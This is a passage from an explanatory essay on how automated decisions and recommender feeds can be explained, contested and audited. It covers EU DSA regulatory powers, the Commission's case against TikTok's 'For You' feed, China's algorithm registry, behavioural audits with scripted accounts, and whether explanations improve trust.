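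They identify three kinds of evidence that, by the company's own standards, can justify overturning a decision. The simplest is *incorrect data*, such as a wrong location recorded by the phone, when the corrected record would have led to a different outcome. Another is *overruling evidence*, which the model never considered, such as the closed road.

The third kind, *predictive multiplicity*, is disagreement between equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, so a company could train 100 versions that perform about equally well overall but disagree about some individuals. Freiesleben and colleagues show that

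chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share of models that suspend, share that do not)

Suppose 70 of the 100 versions would suspend the driver and 30 would not. If suspension is the right decision on the available data, 30 versions are wrong; if it isn't, 70 are. A version picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this driver, assuming that the data are correct and that the company has no good reason to prefer the version it uses. This figure is a good reason for a human to review the case, although it doesn't show which decision is right.

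This weakens the case for counterfactuals less than the paper's title suggests. Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether an explanation justifies reversing a decision, while Huang and Grote ask only whether it justifies a review. A counterfactual that is too weak to justify a reversal can still justify a review. Some errors, though, can justify a review without any explanation of the model. Huang and Grote describe a woman whose mortgage application fails because the bank has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio, whereas showing her the record would always reveal it and would take little effort.

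Other grounds for challenging a decision depend on facts that only the person knows. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. He had reports from earlier jobs showing that his condition had not affected his work. Another applicant might get the same explanation but have no such reports. Sovrano and colleagues note that explanations required by law do not always have to suit the individual and may address an "average" customer. A lawful explanation can therefore leave out the point on which a particular person could win a challenge.

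To address this, Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The limit is meant to protect the model and other people's data. Behm could have asked whether a better personality score would have got him an interview. If the company had to supply every relevant counterfactual itself, it would need three to check two forbidden characteristics, alone and together, and 1,023 to check ten in every combination.

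Critics of the right to explanation reply that it costs too much and holds software to a higher standard than human managers, who seldom explain themselves so fully. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that if a company cannot support a proper challenge to a decision, perhaps it should not automate that decision. This seems right for suspending a driver, because an hour of a reviewer's time costs little compared with weeks of the driver's lost income. It is harder to defend for a platform that removes millions of comments a day.

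Companies also have to prepare before anyone complains. A ride-hailing company that deletes its location records after a day, for example, cannot attach them to the notice. *Enabling contestation*, a dissertation on AI in the courts, argues similarly that judiciaries should adopt technical and organisational safeguards while their AI is still in development.

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides want the right answer, because a bank gains from lending to someone who will repay, but they acknowledge that interests often conflict. A ride-hailing company with too many drivers may lose little by suspending an honest one, and it also runs the model that would generate answers to the driver's questions. The driver could check the three trips against their own records, but could not check the claim that one normal trip would have prevented the suspension.

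## Explaining a platform to regulators

An authority with access to the fraud model could replace one of the three trips with a normal one and run the model again to see whether it still suspends the account. The suspended driver has no way to check this. But regulators seldom take up single cases. They mostly want to know what a system does to millions of people, what the company built it to achieve and what the company knew about the risks.

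A regulator cannot work out how content is distributed across a platform's users from explanations of single outputs. Suppose weight-loss videos make up 2% of what a million teenagers see on a platform. Every teenager might see a few, or 40,000 teenagers might have feeds that are half weight-loss videos while the rest see none. The average is 2% either way, and every video could come with the same accurate notice, "You watched similar videos." A regulator needs figures for the whole group to tell the two situations apart, and only the company has those figures in full.

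Regulators can also use explanations that are too long or technical for most users, because they can hire people who understand code and experimental results. They can compel the company to provide an explanation, too.

### What the DSA lets regulators demand

Article 40(3) of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing of their algorithmic systems" on request (Hannes Snellman, *Art. 40 DSA*). The request can come from the European Commission or from the digital services coordinator, the national authority where the company has its EU base. For TikTok, that is Ireland's media regulator.

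"Testing" may be the most useful word in the article, because platforms usually try a change on some users before giving it to everyone, and the results show how the change affected them. *DSA Recital 96*, part of the law's introduction, lists data on the accuracy, functioning and testing of recommender systems among the things a regulator may request.

The Commission can check what the company tells it. Under Article 69 of the text that the Council of the EU published, its officials can enter the company's premises, copy records, and require the company to give access to its algorithms and explain them. They can also question any member of staff about the subject of the inspection and record the answers. For monitoring, Article 72 lets the Commission appoint outside experts, order access to the company's databases and algorithms, and require the company to keep relevant documents.

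The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its annual income or worldwide turnover for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. A user who receives a false notice in an app cannot threaten the company with a comparable penalty.

Articles 34 and 35 go further by requiring very large platforms to investigate the systemic risks that their services create in the EU. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, minors and people's mental well-being. A platform must assess these risks at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. It must consider how the design of its recommender system affects each risk, and then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and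 hand them over on request.

A platform therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that its model is too complicated to understand. Even if nobody can say why the model showed one teenager a particular video, the company can count how many teenagers get long runs of such videos. If it has not tried, it may have breached Article 34.

### What users learn and what regulators can learn

Article 27, which covers what platforms tell users, and Article 40(3) can apply to the same feed but lead to very different explanations. The DSA does not define "design", "logic", "functioning" or "testing", so the right-hand column below gives a broad but natural reading of them.

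| Aspect of the feed | What Article 27 tells users | What Article 40(3) can tell a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The most significant criteria | All of them, including minor ones |
| Importance of each input | Reasons in words, such as "we value conversation" | The weights, when staff changed them and why |
| Objective | Only what the listed criteria imply | What the model predicts and what the ranking maximises |
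| Fixed rules | Those that count as main parameters | Every filter, threshold and exemption |
| Experiments | Nothing | What the company tested, on whom and with what results |
| Effects on groups | Nothing | What the company has found out about, say, teenagers |

A case from TikTok shows how much a platform's experiments can matter. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review that Bloomberg obtained. TikTok had made design changes to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, who died by suicide in February 2022, aged 16. Before his death, TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing the control group with other users could show how far the changes reduced such streams, which a description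 of the ranking formula could not, although the review cannot show that the changes would have saved him.

However, a company can only explain what it knows. If its engineers have never worked out why the model treats two topics as related, the company cannot explain this in response to a request under Article 40(3). The regulator then has to rely on the results of tests run by the company or by the regulator itself.

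### The case against TikTok's "For You" feed

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its recommendations create "rabbit holes" and that its mitigation measures do not work (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), when someone repeatedly watches videos about weight loss, the system treats this as interest and recommends more. The Commission says that the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of a user's request to see less of something, and that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed "do not sufficiently reduce how often similar content is recommended".

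Martin reports that officials deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They analysed about 20,000 of them with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, and obtained internal documents and data from TikTok. They had spent two and a half years building their tools for such investigations. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

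TikTok called the Commission's claims inaccurate and said that they "distort our platform's architecture and our commitment to user safety", according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). It also said that it gives users "direct and intuitive control". If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

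TikTok's 2025 risk report helps explain the complaint about risk assessment. Isola finds that TikTok acknowledges the danger in the report, calling it "Concentrated Content", and accepts that repeated viewing may harm people even when every video follows the rules. But TikTok rated this danger only as part of a broader category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes spending too long on the app and comparing oneself with others. It rated the category's severity as medium-high, its probability as likely, and the risk remaining after safeguards as medium.

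Anyone can see a gap in the evidence for that last rating without knowing how the model works. TikTok supported the rating with figures on the videos it had removed for breaking its policies on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, spaces out similar videos that do not break its rules. As Isola points out, the removal figures don't show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also did not state how much repetition it tolerates, and it measured how many people had adopted its user controls, not how those controls changed their feeds.

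Most of the case can therefore proceed without an explanation of the model:

| What the Commission has to establish | Evidence that could settle it | Does it require access to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok did not study rabbit holes properly | Its risk assessments and the documents behind them | No |
| Its safeguards do not reduce repetition enough | Counts of similar videos in feeds with and without them | No |
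| Long runs of such videos put vulnerable people at risk | Psychological research and expert opinion | No |
| Viewing time outweighs "Not interested" | Controlled tests, or the ranking formula | Not necessarily |

TikTok's remark about its architecture is mainly relevant to the last row. The experiments by Kaplan and colleagues support the company somewhat there, since pressing the button usually outweighed later watching. Even if that argument succeeded, TikTok would still have to show that it had assessed the risk properly.

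Söderlund, Engström and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating high-reach AI*, describe the evidence on how recommender systems affect people as mixed. TikTok could use that to dispute how much harm its feed causes. But mixed evidence is a poor excuse for not investigating, because uncertainty is a reason to measure the effects, and Article 34 covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones.

The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos. If it wins, knowing how the system works will matter more. To check compliance from outside, officials could run two accounts that differ only in how long they watch, and compare the feeds. If the feeds differed, TikTok might answer that the system was reacting to something else, such as how often each account swiped. An official who could inspect the model's inputs under Article 72 could settle the matter much faster.

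The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. To enforce it, an authority would have to know which signals a system uses, regardless of how the recommendations affect children.

Building cases on poor assessments could discourage companies from studying their own feeds, because an honest study produces evidence that regulators can use against them. TikTok had identified some of the problems itself. Article 34 counters this risk only if a company that did not look for harm fares worse than one that looked, found harm and acted on it. The Commission seems willing to penalise companies for not looking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design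 in breach* (2026) describes another preliminary finding against TikTok, reached in February 2026, over features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. That finding also began with a failure to assess the harm. The Commission is also investigating whether Facebook and Instagram create rabbit holes.

### What the AI Act adds

The DSA leaves companies much freedom over what their internal documents contain. The AI Act is more prescriptive about systems it classes as high-risk. Before selling one, the provider must write technical documentation covering the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, the training data and the test results. The system must also keep logs automatically. Authorities can demand the documentation and the data, but they can obtain source code only if they need it to assess the system and other checks have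 proved insufficient.

These duties would give an authority much of what Article 40(3) provides, without relying on engineers to reconstruct their reasons years later, but they do not apply to feeds like TikTok's. The European Parliament proposed classing the recommender systems of very large social media platforms as high-risk, but the final Act left this out, as Söderlund and colleagues note. The documentation duties do cover credit scoring and some software that assigns work to people, but the delays of 2026 pushed their start back to December 2027.

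Developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document how they trained and tested a model, and give the records to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also give businesses that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and publish a summary of the training content.

Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. The law's heaviest duties apply from four months after the Commission notifies a company. OpenAI will then have to explain ChatGPT's design, logic, functioning and testing if a regulator asks. The design and testing should be much easier to explain than the logic.

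### Disclosure to the public and to overseers

Söderlund and colleagues use David Heald's work on transparency to divide the DSA's transparency rules into horizontal ones, which inform users and the public, and vertical ones, which inform bodies with authority over the company. They consider the vertical rules, such as the duty to assess systemic risks, more progressive because no single user can observe large-scale effects.

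Public disclosure can still be detailed. Since early 2026, very large platforms have had to publish their twice-yearly content moderation reports in a standard format, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* (2026). Previously, platforms used incompatible formats, so nobody could compare the reports properly. Platforms now sort their decisions into fifteen categories, such as fraud and the protection of minors, and state how many decisions software made by itself and how accurate it was. These figures help people judge moderation, but they would not reveal a rabbit hole, because a platform does not moderate the videos in it.

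*The legal significance of independent research based on Article 40 DSA* explains that before the DSA, platforms had no legal duty to share information they wanted to withhold. Article 40(4) now entitles vetted independent researchers to internal data if they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interests, disclose their funding, can keep the data secure and show that they need it to study systemic risks in the EU. The national coordinator approves the researchers and sends their request to the platform.

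The platform then has 15 days to object, and it may do so only if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its trade secrets. A platform that objects must also propose another way to meet the request, and the coordinator decides. Researchers must publish their results free of charge, so the public can learn from them without seeing the data.

Companies and researchers disagree about how specific a data request must be. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, companies fear "fishing expeditions", meaning broad requests without a clear research question. Researchers reply that if they must specify exactly what they are looking for, they will miss risks that nobody has anticipated. The researchers have the stronger argument on rabbit holes, because the videos involved follow the rules, and someone who could request data only on rule-breaking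 videos would never have found the problem.

Practice has also lagged behind the law. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that platforms have been restricting access to their data, partly to keep it from competing AI developers, and that some have hinted at legal action against researchers. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached its duties to give researchers access to public data.

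### Whether disclosure helps manipulators

The most common objection to disclosure is that people will use it to cheat. X gave this reason for withholding the instructions of its spam detector. If a platform announced that it blocks accounts that post the same link more than five times an hour, spammers would stop at five. Ordinary users, whom the explanation was meant to inform, would then see more spam.

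The risk that disclosure will help people game a platform depends on what the platform discloses. A fixed limit is easy to evade once someone knows it. Knowing that a platform favours videos people watch to the end is less useful to a cheat, who still has to make such a video or pay for fake viewers, though this knowledge can push honest creators towards cliffhangers. Knowing that 4% of teenagers get long runs of weight-loss videos would not help anyone game a feed. Platforms could therefore disclose much of what the public needs to judge them, including their objectives and their measured effects on people, with little risk of manipulation.

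The usual reply is that companies can give the remaining details to regulators alone, and the DSA follows this approach. Under Article 42, a platform must publish its risk assessment, its safeguards and its audit report, but it may remove passages that would reveal confidential information, create serious security weaknesses or harm users. It must then send the complete versions to the Commission and the national coordinator, with its reasons for each removal.

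Requiring companies to give reasons for what they cut discourages them from removing embarrassing material, but only if someone at the regulator reads the reasons and objects. The public cannot tell whether this happens. It also cannot fully check the Commission's own work, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret, as X does, to prevent gaming. TikTok will get to challenge the evidence, but users have to trust a regulator's conclusions about a system they cannot inspect.

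Restricting detail to regulators also has a drawback, since outsiders sometimes notice what officials miss. A blog post on X's published code revealed that the spam detector skips government accounts. A regulator with the same code might never have objected, especially since the exemption benefits governments. As a compromise, platforms could publish detection rules after replacing them. Spammers would gain little from the old rules, and the public could still find out whom the platform had exempted.

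### China's algorithm filings

China requires companies to submit explanations soon after launch, whether or not a regulator suspects a problem. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require a filing from every provider whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The provider has ten working days from launch to tell the Cyberspace Administration of China what type of algorithm it uses and for what purpose. It must also submit a report assessing the algorithm's risks and a text for publication, and must update the filing when the details change.

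The Cyberspace Administration of China published the first 30 entries in its algorithm registry in August 2022, including algorithms from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The public entries are short. ByteDance's entry for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, explained that the system infers users' interests from what they click, comment on, like and dislike. A European user could learn about as much from a notice under Article 27 of the Digital Services Act. As in the EU, only the authorities receive the fuller account.

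An advantage of the Chinese system is that the authorities have a basic record of every major recommender system from the start, while EU regulators have to know enough to ask for an explanation of a feed. But Chinese companies have less to fear from filing false information. Serious cases carry a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), which is trivial for a company of ByteDance's size.

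The two systems differ most in what the explanations are for. The Chinese rules forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction, which is similar to the Commission's concern about TikTok, but they also require providers to promote "mainstream values". An official who knows how a feed ranks posts can use this to protect teenagers or to suppress criticism of the government. The DSA guards against its use to suppress criticism by letting regulators use Article 40 data only to monitor compliance with the DSA. Companies can also challenge the Commission's decisions in court.

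A filing is also only a company's description of its own system. Chinese authorities have the power to inspect algorithms, but the published entries do not show whether anyone has compared a filing with the system in use.

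## Testing a platform without an explanation

To check a company's description of its system, someone has to compare that description with the system in use. Article 37 of the DSA requires every very large platform to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check its compliance with the law. These auditors mostly read documents, inspect code and interview staff. Researchers, journalists and campaigners use behavioural audits, in which they feed a platform controlled inputs and record what it does. They don't need the company's cooperation or an explanation of its model.

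### Methods from accounting

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that three accounting firms, EY, KPMG and Deloitte, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. They used their profession's usual techniques. To check whether users can switch off personalisation, for example, an auditor can read the code and settings behind the switch (inspection), ask engineers how it works (inquiry), or flip the switch and see what happens (re-performance). These techniques suit company accounts because, as *Beyond the Checkbox* explains, an approval procedure that works today will probably work tomorrow, but auditors can't assume the same of a feed whose models change every week.

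*Beyond the Checkbox* compares how the auditors of four platforms checked the same three duties in the first reports, published in late 2024:

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed works | Compared recommendations before and after a change | Checked that the control existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the options worked throughout the period |
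| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Said YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure | Accepted the age that users state | Left TikTok's ways of determining age unexamined |
| Do not target advertising with sensitive data | Checked that advertisers cannot select such data | Noted that contracts assign responsibility for the data | Tested that a filter blocks forbidden keywords |

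KPMG wrote that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" TikTok had made to its recommender systems. This is probably the most useful entry in the table, because a switch that works on the day of the test may not work for the rest of the year. But an auditor that admits such limits can make its client look worse. TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted them, while YouTube received positive conclusions for claims that EY did not back with statistics.

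The auditors also had to apply terms that the DSA leaves undefined, such as "plain and intelligible language" and "directly and easily accessible". *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) shows that the platforms defined these terms differently, so two platforms can pass the same test by meeting different standards. Pinterest defined an accessible control as one that first appears as a pop-up and takes a single click. Facebook required "easy-to-find entry-points", and Snap required only that all users have the tools. TikTok kept its definition out of the published report.

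*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for these audits, encourages this by telling auditors to base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, argues that the platform still cannot be allowed to interpret the law, because the auditor would then only be checking whether the company follows its own interpretation. EY had agreed with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation.

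This approach can miss basic problems. For example, Holznagel points out that EY did not mention that Facebook reset users' choice of a feed without profiling, a practice that a Dutch court later held to be unlawful. Anyone with a phone could have found it by choosing that feed, closing the app and opening it again.

Auditors can also check material that outsiders cannot see. EY compared YouTube's model documentation and code with the main parameters that YouTube publishes, and reported that they matched. But in the same report, EY declined to give "any form of assurance on the design" of YouTube's algorithmic systems. The Commission's rules would have let it go further, because they allow auditors to use methods such as data scraping and adversarial testing. However, they require tests of an algorithm only if the auditor has reasonable doubts about compliance or considers tests necessary.

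### Auditors whom the platform chooses

Platforms select and pay their auditors, so they can replace an auditor that criticizes them. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions about how a platform manages systemic risks. For example, X said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but could not produce the assessment. Albert reports that X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these risks and hired a different firm, BDO, for the second round of audits, published in November 2025.

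BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions on many of the duties the Commission is already investigating. The group reasons that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen. BDO followed this advice. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows such gaps, which leave the public without an audit of the duties a platform is most likely to have breached.

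The gaps also make the overall results hard to interpret. KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditors whose work it counts, calculates that positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% between the first two rounds, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The platforms may have improved, but negative opinions would also become rarer if a critical auditor were replaced by one that withholds its conclusions.

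### A scripted-account audit, step by step

Anyone testing a feed from outside has to distinguish the effect they are looking for from random variation, because two people with identical habits still see different videos. Kaplan and colleagues' experiment on TikTok's "Not interested" button shows how to do this.

1. *Create matched accounts.* To check that copying a viewing history to new accounts worked, the researchers made four copies of an account that watched cooking videos and looked up the next 200 videos TikTok had lined up for each. They did this without reporting any video as watched or skipped, which would have changed the feed. The copies and the original had similar shares of cooking videos, far above those of three fresh accounts.
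2. *Vary one behaviour.* The first trial used two copies for each behaviour: watching, skipping and pressing the button. All six ran at the same time, so a sudden fashion for baking would have affected them equally.
3. *Label the videos.* A language model decided from each video's description, hashtags and other text whether it was about cooking. Compared with four human raters, it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos but rarely mislabelled other videos as cooking. The real shares were therefore probably higher than the reported ones.
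4. *Compare the difference with chance.* The researchers used a standard test for two proportions:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' shares of cooking videos, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of videos they received, and p is the share in both groups together. The accounts that kept watching received 122 cooking videos out of 400, and those that skipped received 64 out of 400. This gives a z of about 4.9, well above the 2.58 needed for the 99% confidence that Kaplan and colleagues required.

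The formula treats each video as an independent draw, but watching one video affects which ones come next, and each group had only two accounts. The z of 4.9 therefore overstates how certain the result is. Repeating the whole experiment with new accounts gives better evidence, and the button beat skipping in 10 of the 15 later runs.

Another way to measure chance is to run a control pair, which is two accounts that do the same thing. When Mosnar and colleagues did this on TikTok, the hashtags in the two feeds overlapped by only 10% on average. If an auditor then found a 10% overlap between an account that likes videos and one that doesn't, they couldn't attribute the difference to the likes, because the feeds would have differed just as much without them.

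Scripted accounts don't behave like people, so some auditors ask real users to donate their data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) carried a Washington Post analysis of viewing histories from nearly 900 American TikTok users. On average, skipping 1.3 videos undid the effect of watching one about cats or politics, but mental health videos were harder to get rid of. Donated histories show what real people see, but are weaker evidence than scripted accounts of why they see it. Someone who becomes depressed may watch sad videos for longer and be shown more of them, and the history would not record the depression.

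An experiment on real users would avoid both problems, but a platform can run one far more easily than an outsider. TikTok ran one when it withheld design changes from about 10% of its users.

### How long a finding lasts

Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months trying to reproduce older audits of TikTok. One earlier team had published incomplete code, and another had linked to a repository that Mosnar's team could not open. TikTok's web pages had changed since the earlier audits and changed again during the new one. About a quarter of the items in the feed were now advertisements. TikTok also banned five of the test accounts near the end of the audit and another fifteen afterwards.

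In one of the earlier studies, the feeds of a control pair overlapped by 35%, compared with 10% in 2025. The earlier studies also found that watching more than three-quarters of a video made little further difference, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos four times had a strong effect.

TikTok may have changed its recommender system in the meantime, but people were also uploading different videos, and the older methods had faults. In some earlier tests, accounts watched the videos they were supposed to be interested in for less time than other videos. Without a record of the videos that the earlier accounts saw, nobody can now tell how much each cause contributed. Mosnar and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated some of their own tests within a short period. The results of a sound audit can therefore go out of date as the feed changes.

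The choice of measure can also change the result. Mosnar and colleagues compared accounts in the United States with accounts elsewhere to see whether location affects the feed. When they measured the share of hashtags that videos had in common, the similarity between most countries was about a tenth of that between American accounts. When they counted any partly matching hashtag as a match, the similarity fell only from 80–90% to about 65%. A tester could therefore choose a measure that makes location seem to matter a great deal or only moderately.

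An auditor also has to check that the platform registered what the test accounts did. After the experiment, Mosnar and colleagues used the GDPR to request the data TikTok held on the test accounts. The viewing histories were almost complete, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. The same happened to ordinary users of TikTok's website. Following an account may therefore have seemed to matter less than watching a video only because TikTok never registered the follows. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this problem by using the mobile app, which was much harder to automate.

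### Audits that disagree about rabbit holes

In *ClipMind*, Gong, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) used AI models to audit TikTok's recommendations on several subjects. When an account showed interest in food or beauty care, its feed filled with increasingly similar videos. For two niche interests, war and mental health, they found "no evidence of informational rabbit holes of extreme content". The Commission has since reached the preliminary view that TikTok's feed does lead people into rabbit holes.

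The two findings are compatible because Gong and colleagues looked for extreme content, whereas the Commission objects to long runs of similar videos, even if each one follows the rules. A feed in which every second video is a mild clip about loneliness could contain nothing extreme and still be open to the Commission's objection.

Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, measured the amount of mental health content on TikTok and how harmful it was. In January 2026 they ran 30 accounts for a week. Half began by searching for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half for phrases such as "depression help". Some accounts watched mental health videos for longer than other videos, some skipped them, and some treated all videos alike. Mental health content reached about 45% of the feed for accounts that watched it for longer, but only 11–13% for those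 that skipped it. The type of search had little effect on the amount, though accounts that had searched for help and kept watching got more supportive videos. Potentially harmful videos, including some about suicide and self-harm, continued to appear in every group.

The 45% supports the concern about repetition. The evidence on harm is weaker, because a language model labelled the videos and its labels for harm often differed from a human rater's. Jamie and colleagues also conclude that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed, since mental health videos never disappeared. But the experiment had no comparison account that had never searched for the subject, so the remaining 11–13% might be what TikTok shows everybody.

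Results also depend on which users the test accounts imitate. Amnesty International (2025) reported that test accounts posing as teenagers in France were shown videos romanticising suicide within three to four hours of engaging with the feed. Piotr Sapiezynski, who analysed the tests, told Northeastern University that the accounts had only watched or skipped videos. An audit of adult accounts in another country could easily miss such recommendations.

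A small audit can also miss a rabbit hole by luck. Suppose 4% of teenagers have feeds dominated by weight-loss videos, and an auditor runs 30 accounts that behave like randomly chosen teenagers. The chance that none of them gets such a feed is 0.96³⁰, or about 29%. The auditor would need 74 accounts to reduce that chance to 5%.

*Beyond the Checkbox* proposes a test for advertising in which the auditor runs accounts of minors and adults with the same interests. If the minors' accounts do not see significantly fewer personalised advertisements, the auditor concludes that the platform profiles minors. The paper overlooks that a very small audit might find no significant difference even on a platform that treats the two groups differently.

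Auditors who are worried about missing a danger can search for the worst case instead. Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, built a program that learns by trial and error which actions push a feed towards a chosen kind of content. It scores each video from 0 to 1 on how closely it matches a topic and how negative it is. The program then receives a reward for each action:

reward = 1 − (distance of the next video from the target) / √2

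If the target is 1 on both scales, a video that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.5, and one that scores 0.8 on both gets 0.8. The program got TikTok to show twice as much negative mental health content as it did in a control run. This shows what TikTok's system can be led to recommend, but not how common such a feed is, because few users would pursue these videos so methodically.

The Commission can get closer to an answer because it has data on real users. For its earlier preliminary finding on TikTok's addictive design, it examined the company's internal data and documents as well as outside research, according to a statement quoted in datalawgy's *DSA tracker #7*.

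### Effects and causes

Behavioural tests can establish that an effect exists without access to the platform's code. They have shown that TikTok gave a test account false reasons for its recommendations and that a Facebook setting kept resetting itself.

Effects are easier to detect from a platform's behaviour than to explain. In the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, sports betting videos returned to the feed less often than cooking or fitness videos once accounts started watching each topic again. TikTok restricts gambling content, so a rule may have held the betting videos back. Alternatively, TikTok may have had few of them to show. Fitness videos were just as rare in an unpersonalised feed but still came back more often, which is some evidence against a shortage, though five runs per topic are too few to rule it out. An engineer with access to TikTok's filters could check directly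 whether a rule held the betting videos back.

A platform's behaviour is even weaker evidence of what the company intended. Jamie and colleagues suggest that TikTok treats searches that express distress and searches that ask for help alike because its system represents them with similar numbers. If so, perhaps nobody at TikTok decided to treat them alike. But the feeds would look the same if engineers had noticed the problem and left it alone to keep people watching. Only internal records or staff testimony could show which happened.

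Outsiders also cannot reliably work out what would remove an effect. Audits show that watching a video on TikTok brings more like it, but if TikTok ignored viewing time, the system might infer the same interests from comments, shares or searches, and the long runs of similar videos would continue. TikTok could find out by ignoring viewing time for some of its users. Outsiders could then check the result by repeating their audits, if they had kept their code and a record of the videos their accounts were shown the first time.

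## Whether explanations make trust better placed

Few people will read an audit before they believe a search summary or accept the reason given for a suspension. They rely on what is on the screen. Companies and lawmakers often hope that an explanation there will help people trust the system, but that trust is only good for people if the system deserves it.

*Trust* is a person's willingness to depend on a system. *Trustworthiness* depends on the system and the company that runs it, including how often the system is right and whether the company corrects its mistakes. Trust is well placed when it matches trustworthiness.

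Researchers also distinguish trust from *reliance*, which is what people do with a system's advice. According to *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 texts, studies usually measure reliance by people's behaviour and trust by asking them questions, which vary a lot from study to study. As with users' ratings of in-app notices, a high trust score may only mean that people liked what they read.

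### The common argument

In an essay on explainability for the Technical University of Munich, Kara writes that people who understand how a system works are more likely to trust its decisions. Many arguments for explainable AI follow similar reasoning: explanations produce understanding, understanding produces trust, and so a trustworthy design needs explanations.

Explanations make people feel they understand an answer, even a wrong one, which leaves them less inclined to question it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed 308 Americans hard factual questions with answers from a fictitious language model called Theta. Some answers came with an explanation, meaning supporting details rather than an account of how the model worked. Participants rated how well Theta justified its answers on a seven-point scale. With an explanation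 but no links to sources, right answers scored 5.52 and wrong ones 5.51. An explanation also cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65% to 28%.

The link from understanding to trust is weak. In *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2, so explainability accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. They also describe a project in Vienna that built a tool to show residents their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculations but trusted the tool mainly because researchers, not a company, had made it. Understanding a system should sometimes reduce trust. For example, a seller who learns that a marketplace sells its first page to sponsors should trust its rankings less.

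The conclusion about trustworthy design doesn't follow either. Adding a notice to a fraud model does not make the model more accurate. Engineers can make a system more trustworthy by using explanations to find and fix faults, but this works even if no user sees the explanations. Atf and Lewis borrow a distinction between "trust empowerment", giving people all the relevant information and letting them decide how far to trust, and "trust enforcement", selecting information to make them trust. A company that chooses a flattering baseline for its SHAP explanations is practising trust enforcement.

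### How trust can rise while judgement gets worse

Suppose a system gives advice on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. People can accept or reject each piece of advice. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70 of 80 (87.5%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 47.5 points | 15 points |
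| All answers accepted | 78 | 92 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 80 |

With explanations, people were worse at telling the system's right answers from its wrong ones. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrank by more than two-thirds. Without explanations, people made two more correct decisions than the system would have made by itself, but with explanations they did no better than if they had accepted every answer. A company that judged the explanations by counting acceptances would still consider them a success.

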